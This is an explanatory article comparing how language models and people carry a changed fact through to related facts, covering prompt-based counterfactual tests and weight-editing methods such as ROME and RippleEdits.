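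Hase and colleagues built a dataset with rules they set themselves, so that the correct answers would be beyond dispute. They took people, places and other subjects from Wikidata, an open database, and specified which properties depend on which. A person's occupation, for example, depends on where the person studied. They then generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences and used them to train a small model with 83 million weights from scratch. The model memorised more than 90 percent of the 100,000 facts.

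Alongside it they set up an ideal reasoner that counts how often each statement occurs and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence. It predicts an occupation like this, adding up over all the schools:

P(occupation | person) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school | person)

Editing someone's school changes the last term, and therefore the predicted occupation. When the researchers edited Grace Stone Coates's school, the ideal reasoner's most likely occupation for her changed from Hollywood producer to politician. After the same edit, the language model predicted the new school but did not make the corresponding change to her occupation.

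The same thing happened across the 5,000 test cases. The model gave the edited fact correctly 100 percent of the time, and its answers about other subjects hardly changed. But in the cases where the ideal reasoner changed its answer about a dependent fact, the model's answers matched the ideal reasoner's 97 percent of the time before the edit and 1 percent after it. The edit need not have destroyed any knowledge to cause this drop, because the right answer had changed in all of these cases. The model didn't even extend the edit to the same sentence with "is true" added to the end.

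The model was tiny, and Hase and colleagues say it lacked basic logical skills that larger models have. Its probabilities for logically connected sentences were incoherent even before editing. The researchers also tried only one editing method, a light form of finetuning.

The ideal reasoner's formula predicts an occupation from the school alone and does not include what the texts report about Coates's own career. A biographer who discovered that a film producer had studied somewhere else would correct the school and leave the career as it was. So the 1 percent result shows that the edit did not spread along a dependence that held throughout the training text, but not whether a sensible human reader would have changed the same answers.

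### Minds in fragments

In 1982 Lewis described three beliefs he had once held about Princeton: that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. He had held all three because he used different fragments of his system of beliefs in different situations, and never all of them together. Once he noticed the conflict, he immediately came to believe that both the street and the railway ran roughly northeast to southwest.

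Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo turned this idea into a theory of how people access what they know. In *Fragmentation and information access* (2019), they argue that a list of what somebody knows explains what they do only if it also specifies the conditions under which they can access each item. Many English speakers struggle to name a word that ends in "mt", yet agree immediately that "dreamt" is one. Their *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* represents a single state of mind by several sets of probabilities, each for a different kind of choice. On this theory, a language model that recalls a fact in one format but not in another has a limitation that people also have.

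Andy Egan argues in *Seeing and believing* that fragmentation can be useful even to people who could hold more in mind at once. Perception and other sources sometimes supply false beliefs automatically, and a false belief does less damage in a fragmented mind because it doesn't reach everything else.

### People who accept a correction and reason as before

Psychologists have a standard experiment that resembles a propagation test. Participants read a story about a warehouse fire and learn that somebody had left oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. Later in the story, the police correct this and report that the closet was empty. The participants then answer questions that don't mention the closet's contents, such as what could have caused the explosions. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, summarise the usual result.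 Participants mention the gas cylinders less after the correction, but still more often than people who never read the false report. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, repeated the original 1994 experiment with 44 French speakers. Half read the false report and its correction, while the others read from the start that the closet was empty. Both groups remembered the story equally well, scoring just over 5 out of 8. Participants also divided 60 points among possible answers to six questions. On average, the misled group gave 21.7 points to answers that fitted the false report, and the other group gave 15.8. The false report therefore added about six points, and the rest reflected what anyone might guess about a fire. Relative to the spread of individual scores, the difference was less than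 half as large as in 1994, and its true size is uncertain because the study had so few participants.

The effect can occur even when people remember the correction, according to *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010). It also depends heavily on the story. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, 65 percent of the readers who got a plain correction to the fire story acknowledged it but still used the false report at least once, compared with 22 percent for a story about a van crash. Sometimes the effect doesn't appear. *Did he or didn't he* found mixed evidence for it in three experiments on how people judge a man called John after a report about his behavior, such as that he had an affair, is retracted.

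One early explanation resembles the problem of editing a language model. *Memory and Discredited Information*, by Johnson and Seifert, describes how people draw inferences from the false report while they read, store them, and later can't find and change them all. If so, an immediate correction should work better than a late one, since fewer inferences would have built up. In Johnson and Seifert's 1994 experiments, it worked no better. Giving readers a replacement cause did help. Those told that the fire was arson relied less on the gas cylinders, presumably because the story still explained how the fire started.

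Recent evidence favours the view that readers build a picture of the event and then fail to rebuild it completely. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, gave 435 people a report about the shutdown of a waterworks, in which either a journalist or a blogger supplied the original claim and either a journalist or a blogger withdrew it. The reputation of these sources affected people's later judgements only if they learned it before reading the claims. People who learned it afterwards, but still before they made their judgements, ignored it. If the trouble were simply a failure to recall the correction at the end, late information about the sources should have helped too. (Incomplete rebuilding alone could not explain some of the other results.)

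### Fire experts and trapeze artists

Experts can hold contradictory knowledge in their own field. In *Knowledge partitioning*, Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000) asked experienced firefighters to predict how bush fires would spread. Fire tends to run uphill and with the wind, so its direction is hard to predict when the wind blows downhill. Under identical physical conditions, the experts expected a fire to go uphill against the wind if it was described as a back-burn (a fire that firefighters light to starve an advancing fire of fuel), but downhill if it was described as a fire to be controlled. Novices' predictions didn't depend on the label in this way, so the experts had evidently acquired this dependence with experience. It makes some sense, because crews light back-burns only in light winds, when the slope matters more.

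Laboratory experiments have produced the same division in newly learned knowledge. In *Context gated knowledge partitioning in categorization* (2003), people learned to sort items into categories while a cue indicated which part of the problem they were in. Many of them learned a separate rule for each cue, and the knowledge they showed under one cue did not affect their answers under the other.

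Researchers disagree more about whether ordinary ideas about physics form a coherent whole. Andrea diSessa holds that untaught physics is "knowledge in pieces", hundreds or thousands of small explanations that come to mind in particular situations. His opponents say that pupils have something closer to a theory. In one study, they classified almost 90 percent of 105 pupils, from kindergarten to high school, as using a single meaning of "force" consistently across 27 questions. diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, followed that study's method closely but could not confirm its result. When they added new situations, their pupils' answers changed with features that the original questions had not varied.

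They also recount an experiment by Michael Ranney, who asked people to draw the paths of a pendulum weight and a trapeze artist, each released in mid-swing. The physics is the same in both cases, but only 20 percent drew matching paths. Even among people who called the two situations fundamentally similar, only 31 percent of the drawings matched.

diSessa and colleagues conclude that pupils' ideas are neither chaotic nor strongly systematic, and that nobody has defined "coherent" and "fragmented" well enough to settle the dispute. Later results have varied substantially from study to study, as Clark, Menekse and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence*, observe.

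### Does a missed consequence show a lack of understanding?

People who understand a fact often fail to carry a change in it through to related facts. Readers who can repeat the correction still blame the gas cylinders, and firefighters with years of experience give opposite answers about the same fire when it is described differently. It would be odd to say that these firefighters don't understand fire, but they don't use the same knowledge under every description. If the answer key is right, a model's missed consequence supports the same conclusion about the model, but not the conclusion that it doesn't understand the changed fact.

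People's failures to update their beliefs don't excuse a model that keeps its old answer after someone has pointed out the contradiction and after it has shown that it can do the reasoning in a neutral case. In the fire experiments, the correction removed much of the original claim's influence on readers, and Lewis only had to notice the conflict in his beliefs to repair it. A fair comparison also requires that people and models receive the new fact in the same way. The readers in the fire experiments read the correction, much as a model reads a premise in its prompt. Nobody has altered a single fact directly in a person's brain and then asked about related facts, so there is no human result to compare with a failed edit to a model's weights.

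## Do models follow through on a changed premise stated in the prompt?

When a prompt changes a fact, the old version is still in the model's weights, and the model can revert to it at different stages of an answer.

Suppose a user tells a model that cats are vegetarians and asks about feeding them. The model may disregard the premise and recommend fish. It may accept the premise but miss a consequence, for example by predicting that pet-food factories will buy as much fish as ever. Or it may follow the premise at first, recommending cabbage, but suggest tuna as a treat two paragraphs later. All three answers include fish, so a count of wrong answers doesn't distinguish between these failures.

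### Vegetarian cats and sums in base 9

*Counterfactual reasoning*, which appeared in 2022 and in a fuller version in 2023, tested five models of the time on 10,720 generated items that open with a changed premise. One item begins "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with", and the test compares the probabilities that a model gives to "cabbages" and "fish" as the next word. GPT-3 preferred the ending that fit the changed premise in 71.3 percent of the items. It preferred that ending in 14.7 percent without the opening sentence, and in 2.5 percent after an opening such as "Because cats are carnivores".

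A model could get this result without reasoning from the premise, by making vegetables more likely whenever "vegetarians" is nearby. To test this, the researchers kept the opening but started the next sentence with "In reality", which makes fish the right answer again. GPT-3's preference for cabbages fell from 71.3 to 28 percent. RoBERTa's fell only from 61.4 to 57.3 percent, and GPT-2's from 53.7 to 51.9, so those models had mostly been responding to the word. GPT-3 also responded partly to the word, since its preference fell only from 68.8 to 56.2 percent on a smaller set of items from psychological experiments.

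A last variation replaced the cats with "the pets", whose diet a model has no particular knowledge of. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they aren't, yet GPT-3 preferred fish in only 47.6 percent of the generated items of this kind, compared with 73.8 percent when there was no opening sentence. The grammar did have some effect, since "Because the pets are vegetarians" lowered the figure further, to 32.2 percent.

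Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of familiar tasks instead of changing facts. In one of their eleven tasks, models added two-digit numbers in base 9. Base 9 has no digit for nine, so a column that adds up to nine is written as 0 with 1 carried, and 27 plus 62 is 100 instead of 89. Other tasks included chess with a changed starting position, guitar chords on a retuned guitar, and logic puzzles in which corgis are reptiles and reptiles are plants. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 mostly did better than chance under the new rules, but consistently and substantially worse than under the usual ones.

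Wu and colleagues also checked that the models had understood the new rule by asking an easier question that depends on it. For base 9, they asked for the next whole number after a given one. A model that says 20 comes after 18 is evidently using base 9. The models usually passed these checks and still did worse on the full task, so much of their difficulty was in deriving the answer. They also tended to do better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. The drop in performance outside base 10 suggests that part of the models' skill at addition was tied to that base, but it doesn't prove that they were merely reciting, since people would be slower in base 9 too.

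### Accepting that a fact has changed

The simplest test of whether a model accepts a new fact is to state it in the prompt and ask for it back, with no consequences to work out. Even this test has produced contradictory results. DYNAMICQA and MULAN, two sets of test questions from 2024, both compared facts that change over time, such as who is president, with facts that don't. DYNAMICQA reports that models are more resistant to new information about changeable facts, while MULAN reports that such facts are easier to update.

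In *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) reproduced both results and tried each method on the other's data. MULAN's method uses facts that a model already gives confidently. The prompt begins with "Imagine that", states an altered version of the fact, and then gives the same statement unfinished for the model to complete. With MULAN's facts, Llama 2 Chat gave the new answer 52 percent of the time for changeable facts and 39 percent for fixed ones. With DYNAMICQA's facts, the order reversed, to 27 percent for changeable facts and 44 percent for fixed ones.

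The way DYNAMICQA labels facts explains some of this. It treats a fact as changeable if Wikipedia's editors had revised it often enough, but 1,369 of its 2,495 changeable facts had an edit count of only two, one more than the fixed facts. An edit to the name of a film's director, for example, is more likely to correct an error than to record a change of director.

The form of the new information may matter more than the kind of fact. When Dey and colleagues replaced "Imagine that" with short Wikipedia-style passages, Llama 2 Chat switched to the new answer for 80 percent of MULAN's changeable facts and 70 percent of its fixed ones. These rates are higher than those with "Imagine that", but the two methods also select and score facts differently, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to the passages.

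Dey and colleagues also ran three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. They report that the 4-billion-weight model updated changeable facts more easily, while the 1-billion and 12-billion models did the opposite. But the differences for those two were only 0.7 and 0.1 percentage points, which I would call a tie. They conclude that it is still unclear whether text in the prompt reliably settles such conflicts, although they cite earlier work in which a correction in the prompt often worked better than an edit to the weights. They tested no model with more than 12 billion weights.

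Findings seem to conflict on whether existing knowledge helps a model follow a changed premise. Dey and colleagues cite research in which a model was less receptive to new information the more firmly it had memorised the old fact. *Counterfactual reasoning* reports that models with a firmer grasp of what cats really eat were better at switching to cabbages. Both could be true. A strong memory of the old fact may make the premise harder to accept, but a model with more knowledge of cats probably also has more knowledge of vegetarians, which it needs to infer that vegetarian cats would eat cabbages.

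### Tables that contradict what the model remembers

A company's database may contain private, recent or deliberately hypothetical figures, and anyone who asks about it wants the answer in the database. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, tested whether models give that answer, using real records of football transfers. They made a copy in which they swapped details such as countries' capitals, clubs' stadiums and players' citizenship, but kept the structure the same. The models saw extracts from either the original or the altered copy, without being told which.

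Of the 214 questions, 61 required reading a single row of one table. Another 79 required following a link between tables, for example from a player to the player's country and then to its capital. The remaining 74 required finding the right records, such as a player's latest transfer before some date, and then looking something up or comparing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the ten models, first with the real data and then with the altered data.

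| Model | Single row | Linked tables | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98.4 → 100 | 94.9 → 88.6 | 94.6 → 89.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100 → 100 | 94.9 → 84.8 | 77.0 → 58.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4 → 96.7 | 89.9 → 69.6 | 66.2 → 55.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 96.7 → 98.4 | 92.4 → 72.2 | 59.5 → 44.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.5 → 68.9 | 78.5 → 35.4 | 40.5 → 31.1 |

The single-row questions test only whether a model accepts the changed premise, and the first four models had almost no trouble with them. They read off a false capital as readily as a true one. Their accuracy fell when they had to combine entries. A model might take a player's country from the table and then supply the capital from memory. Wang and Liu read the explanations given with answers that had changed and found that many relied on real-world facts.

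The paper concludes that the accuracy gap between real and altered data widens as questions get harder, but its figures only partly support this. For most models, the gap grew sharply from single-row questions to questions about linked tables. However, only GPT-5.4 Mini, of the ten models, lost more accuracy at each successive level, and six lost the most on linked tables. The weaker models had less accuracy to lose on the hardest questions because they already got so many wrong with the real data.

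Some of the gap may have other causes. The two versions of a question can name different players or clubs, and one may be harder. Wang and Liu also didn't ask the models the same questions without any tables, so nobody knows which real facts each model had memorised.

### Working out the physics of another world

In the real world, a steady push makes an object go faster and faster, since force equals mass times acceleration (F = ma). Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, invented a world in which force equals mass times velocity (F = mv), so a steady push gives a steady speed and the object stops as soon as the push ends. A block under a steady push in that world travels twice as far in twenty seconds as in ten, whereas in ours it would travel four times as far, starting from rest and without friction.

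Zhang's test demands more than accepting a premise, because the models had to discover the law themselves from twelve everyday observations, such as a stone that drops straight down the instant it leaves a moving hand. They had to find rules that explained the observations without using words like "mass" or "friction". In a fresh session, the model received only its own rules and restated them precisely. It used the restated rules to predict new cases in another session, and reviewed its work in a last one.

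The second world followed Aristotle's physics, where heavier things fall faster and smoke rises because its natural place is above. In the third, which Zhang calls Decay World, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1 percent a second for no reason. A pendulum swings less and less in still air, and tea goes cold in a perfectly insulated chamber. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted each world five times. The table shows how many attempts passed.

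| World | Model | Finding rules | Restating them | Predicting | Whole attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| F = mv | GPT-5.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| F = mv | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Aristotle | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Aristotle | GPT-5.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Aristotle | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Decay | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
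| Decay | GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Decay | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first two worlds, a whole attempt passed only if the model had also organised its rules well. GPT-5.5 failed all three of its unsuccessful attempts under F = mv on this check, because its lists of rules were repetitive or poorly connected, although its physics was right every time. Claude found the right rules in all five attempts but dropped or distorted one of them in two of the restatements, failing to keep to a premise it had already worked out.

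Gemini's results are harder to interpret. Zhang reports that it brought F = ma back in four of its five attempts. Yet three of those four passed the prediction stage, where Gemini had only its own restated rules to use, and rules containing F = ma should have produced wrong predictions. Strict marking may explain some of those four failures, since a single forbidden word was enough for a fail. None of the 45 numerical predictions the models made under F = mv went in the wrong direction or used the ratio from ordinary physics.

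The marking was strict in Aristotle's world as well. Zhang counted it as a leak of modern physics when Claude wrote that it would not assume a feather falls just like an iron ball. One question was about a feather in a chamber with no air, and Claude lost marks for saying that the feather would fall straight down. The expected answer was that the situation is impossible, because Aristotle thought a vacuum could not exist. But the twelve observations never mention a vacuum, so a reader who had never heard of Aristotle might well give Claude's answer.

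Decay World gives the best view of models that accept a premise and then miscalculate what follows from it. Of 60 numerical predictions, 37 were right, 23 had the right direction but the wrong amount, and none had the wrong direction. A flywheel that starts at 200 radians per second should after 100 seconds be turning at

200 × 0.99^100 ≈ 73 radians per second

The most common mistake was to bring in energy, which the observations never mention. If the energy shrank by 1 percent a second instead, the flywheel would still be turning at 200 × 0.99^50 ≈ 121, because the rate of spin varies with the square root of the energy. A model that makes this mistake applies the premise that everything runs down, but uses a real-world formula to calculate how fast.

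The score of 0 out of 15 understates how well the models did. An attempt failed if even one of its five predictions was wrong, and Decay World's law is not entirely clear. If a top's rate of spin falls by 1 percent a second, the time it takes to turn once must rise, so not every measurable quantity can shrink. Another question was about the radius of an orbit after a minute. The observations include shrinking orbits but no rate, and the expected answer applies the 1 percent to the radius. Five attempts per world are also too few to rank the three models.

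### Changing a premise and changing it back

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, distinguish understanding that a question is about an altered world from inferring what is true there. Their example is "Suppose 6 is a prime number. Then is 6 divisible by 2?" A model has to recognise the supposition and then reason from it. (The right answer depends on what it holds fixed, since 6 is also still twice 3.)

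In one test, a model answers an ordinary question, makes up a change to it and answers again, then makes up a second change that restores the original and answers a third time. The first and third answers should match, so the test needs no answer key. In one case Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, had to find how many bouncy balls Sophie had bought, given 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 rings and a total of 62 toys. It correctly answered 14, then raised the total to 70 and correctly answered 22. To undo this change, it put the total back to 62 but also cut the stuffed animals from 8 to 6, and got 16. Its arithmetic was correct, but it had lost track of the original situation.

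A match is weaker evidence that a model follows through than a mismatch is that it doesn't, because a model that ignored both changes and answered 14 three times would pass. Lin and colleagues saw similar behavior when they rewarded a small Llama model for matching answers and trained it for longer than usual. In its third answer to a question about somebody's age, the model wrote that the new rule called for a random number but repeated its first answer.

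Matching answers do carry some information, though. Lin and colleagues had models try again until their first and third answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. This raised most models' scores on school maths problems with an added condition or a distracting detail. On altered programming problems, it helped the Llama models and hurt the others. All the models were small, and the method alone doesn't show whether a mismatch came from a badly chosen change or from bad reasoning about it.

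### Long answers to open questions

Keeping to a changed premise is harder in an answer of several pages than in a single sentence. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models 220 questions drawn from sources such as the website *xkcd What If* and alternate-history forums. A typical premise is that smartphones never caught on. The models were answering direct questions, not writing fiction, so an oversight can't be explained as imitation of a careless novelist.

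Nobody knows what would have happened without smartphones, so the researchers graded the explanations rather than the conclusions. GPT-5.4 split each answer into claims and the causal links between them. One score is the percentage of those links that the answer clearly supports. The other comes from a checklist for each question, with items such as staying with the premise and explaining the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two. GPT-5.5 scored 64.6 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56.3, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3-Max and GLM-5.1 scored between 52 and 55.1.

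Wang and colleagues then sorted the problems in answers that scored below 60. Of these weak answers, 14.5 percent of GPT-5.5's drifted from the premise, as did 30.3 percent of Claude's and 35 to 39 percent of the other models'. So even weak answers usually kept to the premise. Missing or unsupported causal links were more common, at 49 to 70 percent.

That comparison partly reflects the scoring method, which gives low scores to answers with many unsupported links. The checkers' mistakes also affect it. Human reviewers rejected about one link in ten in GPT-5.4's work, and a link that the answer never asserted would probably count against the model being tested. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as the winning model. GPT-5.4's final scores followed human judgement fairly well, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between two humans.

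The models did better on questions about science and technology than on those about history and society. GPT-5.5's scores for causal links were 72.8 and 57.4, respectively. Physical laws limit what could follow from a changed premise about planets, but many different histories could follow if an empire had never fallen, and a model has to argue for the one it picks.

### What size and written reasoning change

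Small and large models tend to fail at different stages. Wang and Liu tested two sizes of Qwen3.5, with about 2 billion and 9 billion weights. When a question needed a single table row, swapping in false data lowered the small model's accuracy by 14.8 percentage points and the large model's by 1.6. On the hardest questions, the large model was far more accurate with the altered data (55.4 percent, against 35.1), but the false data lowered its accuracy by 10.8 points, compared with 8.1 for the small model. Greater size nearly eliminated the failure to accept the table's data, but not the tendency to fall back on memory partway through a longer calculation.

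Frontier models, the most capable of their time, start to fail on harder tasks. In Zhang's tests, they made no numerical errors with a single strange law, but began to make them when one law had to cover pendulums, tea and orbits together. Llama 2 and a 1-billion-weight Gemma sometimes reject a plain premise, but that doesn't mean that frontier models do.

Written reasoning gives a model a chance to notice a mistake, and Wu and colleagues compared answers with and without it. Asking the models to think step by step generally raised their scores under altered rules, but a clear gap remained between those scores and their scores under the usual rules. Wang and Liu asked for an answer and a brief explanation without telling the models to reason in steps, so the gaps they found may be larger than the same models would show if they worked through the tables first.

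One of Lin and colleagues' examples shows how the extra text can help. Pamela needs an ounce of sunscreen for each hour outdoors, four hours a day for eight days, and a bottle holds eight ounces, so she needs four bottles. Qwen3 8B changed the problem so that she applies it every two hours, which reduces the answer to two bottles. Given worked examples to imitate, it then tried to undo the change by restoring the hourly schedule and doubling the bottle size, and answered two again. Without the examples, it wrote in its usual, more rambling style. It first cut the trip to four days, then wrote that this didn't restore the original problem, and corrected its answer to four bottles.

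However, models don't always catch their mistakes when they look for them. In the last stage of Zhang's test, each model received all its earlier answers and had to say which step, if any, was wrong. Among the attempts that contained an error in the physics, the models reported no error in 5 of 6 under F = mv, 7 of 9 in Aristotle's world and 10 of 15 in Decay World.

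## What happens to related facts when one fact is edited in the weights?

Editing a fact in a model's weights usually doesn't change the facts that depend on it, although some of the best-known evidence for this comes from tests with odd premises. The dependent facts ought to change if the edit replaced the old fact instead of competing with it, as a premise in the prompt does.

### How ROME changes one fact

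The method that changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome in a model's weights is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Meng and colleagues divide a fact into a subject (the Eiffel Tower), a relation (is in the city of) and an object (Paris). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object.

They first looked for the part of the model that supplies the object. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded the vectors at every layer. Then they ran the same prompts with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's name. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. They then kept the noise but restored one original vector at a time. Restoring the vector for the last token of the subject's name, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 of the lost points. The feed-forward parts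 of the middle layers accounted for most of this effect.

ROME therefore edits the feed-forward part of one middle layer. The last step in that part multiplies a vector k by a weight matrix W. Meng and colleagues treat W as a kind of lookup table, in which the key k identifies the subject and the product Wk is the value returned.

To edit the Tower's city, ROME first finds the Tower's key, k\*, by averaging the keys that the name produces after 50 short random texts. It then searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". The search penalises any change in how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the Tower remains a tower. Finally, ROME replaces W with a new matrix Ŵ that returns v\* for k\*:

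Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* is a single number. The vector Λ is the gap between the value that the edit needs and the value that the old matrix gives, divided by that number. Multiplying the new matrix by the Tower's key shows that the edit works:

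Ŵk\* = Wk\* + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* = Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*

For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. This update changes the outputs for the sampled keys less than any other change to W that maps k\* to v\*. The procedure does not refer to Italy or the Tiber, and it treats changes to the outputs for other keys as interference.

By the standards of 2022, ROME worked very well. Meng and colleagues tested it on CounterFact, their collection of false facts. After an edit, GPT-J gave the new object a higher probability than the old one 99.9 percent of the time, and 99.1 percent of the time when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects where the old object was still right, GPT-J gave the old object the higher probability 78.9 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent before editing. Ordinary finetuning also taught GPT-J the new fact, but reduced that figure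 to 10.3 percent.

Some edits seemed to spread to related facts. When the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had worked with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and had invented the first vaccine. Both details suit a medical career, but the model made them up. The edits work in only one direction. An edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a separate edit.

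### A new sibling for Prince

CounterFact does not test dependent facts. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced RippleEdits, the first benchmark to test several kinds of consequence together. "Ripple effects" are the changes that an edit should cause in other facts. One of their edits gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows how each of their six criteria applies to this edit.

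| Criterion | Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Prince, since being siblings is mutual |
| Composition with a fact about the new object | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Carminowe's profession now counts |
| Composition with a fact about another subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe is now one, since Prince founded the label |
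| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe is now one, since this is Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same woman as before |

The last answer is debatable. Cohen and colleagues describe a logical rule by which a person's mother can be inferred from a sibling's mother, and this rule would give Prince a new mother. The two men could be half-brothers, but that isn't part of the edit. The news that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots raises the same difficulty.

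RippleEdits contains three groups of edits: 2,000 facts recently added to Wikidata, 1,000 invented changes about popular subjects, and 1,000 other invented changes. Cohen and colleagues scored only successful edits, and only test questions whose underlying facts the model had known before the edit. They compared ROME with MEND, which trains a second network to convert an ordinary training step into a more targeted change of weights, and MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once. These are GPT-2's percentages of correct answers, averaged over the three groups.

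| Criterion | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Composition, new object | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Composition, another subject | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Relation specificity | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The edited models handled aliases well, getting at least 86.8 percent right with every method. Perhaps the most damaging result is in the bottom row of the table, where the models got more than 60 percent wrong on facts that should have stayed the same. The edits therefore failed to change some facts they should have changed and damaged others about the same subject.

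After GPT-J was edited with ROME, it passed 53.8 percent of the logical generalization tests for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5 percent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because popular subjects have more facts connected to them.

Cohen and colleagues classified 200 failed tests of dependent facts for each of three models edited with ROME. The model gave the old answer in only 20.5 to 27 percent of them. In 31 to 45 percent it avoided answering, with text such as "unknown" or "a mystery", and in the rest it named something else or wrote irrelevant text. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the old dependent fact survived intact.

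### The same fact in the prompt

Cohen and colleagues also tried leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact. This method got the best scores overall. On average it beat ROME by 29 points with the 7-billion-weight LLaMA and by more than 10 points with the larger GPT-NeoX. GPT-3, whose weights outsiders could not edit, averaged between 77.7 and 90.3 percent across the three groups of edits. Its weak point was logical generalization, where it scored 31 percent for popular subjects. In a sample of 100 logical generalization questions, it did not answer 49.

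Stating a new fact in the prompt doesn't always work better than editing the weights. In *RIPPLECOT*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on the part of RippleEdits about popular subjects. GPT-J scored 26.1 percent with an "Imagine that" prompt and 48.4 percent after a ROME edit. Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA with further training, did better with the prompt, scoring 82 percent compared with 68.7 after the edit. GPT-J was perhaps worse at using the information in its prompt. When Zhao and colleagues added five worked examples of reasoning from a new fact, GPT-J's score rose to 47.5 percent and Vicuna's to 89.8.

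### Questions that need a chain of facts

If Rishi Sunak replaces Boris Johnson as British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested edited models on questions like this, which require chains of two to four facts. Some edits are invented, and others record real changes between 2021 and 2023. They kept only chains for which GPT-J could recall every original fact, and counted a chain as answered if the model correctly answered any of three wordings of the question.

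The table gives GPT-J's results in percent. "Recall" is how often it gave the new fact itself.

| Method | Invented edits: recall | Direct answer | With written reasoning | Real changes: recall | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, old answers | – | 40.5 | 39.5 | – | 34.3 | 46.8 |
| Finetuning | 46.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 19.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 | 99.0 | 16.0 | 38.2 |
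| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 | 100 | 0.3 | 11.3 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 100 | 0.3 | 4.8 |

Failure to recall the separate facts explains little of this. After ROME edited invented facts into GPT-J, the model could recall every fact in the chain in 84.6 percent of cases, but it answered the question that joined them in only 7.4 percent. Before editing, it answered only 40.5 percent of such questions even though it could recall every fact involved, so editing accounts for the drop from 40.5 to 7.4 percent but not for the earlier failures.

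Zhong and colleagues conclude that the methods hard-code a new fact instead of integrating it. Their alternative, MeLLo, leaves the weights unchanged and keeps the new facts in a list outside the model. The model splits a question into steps, answers each step from memory, and checks its answer against the most relevant item on the list. With MeLLo, GPT-J correctly answered 38.9 percent of the questions about invented edits and 85.9 percent of those about real changes, so it could evidently follow many of these chains when given the new fact as text. But MeLLo depends on finding the right item, and GPT-J's score fell to 14.2 percent when the list held the edits for 3,000 invented cases at once.

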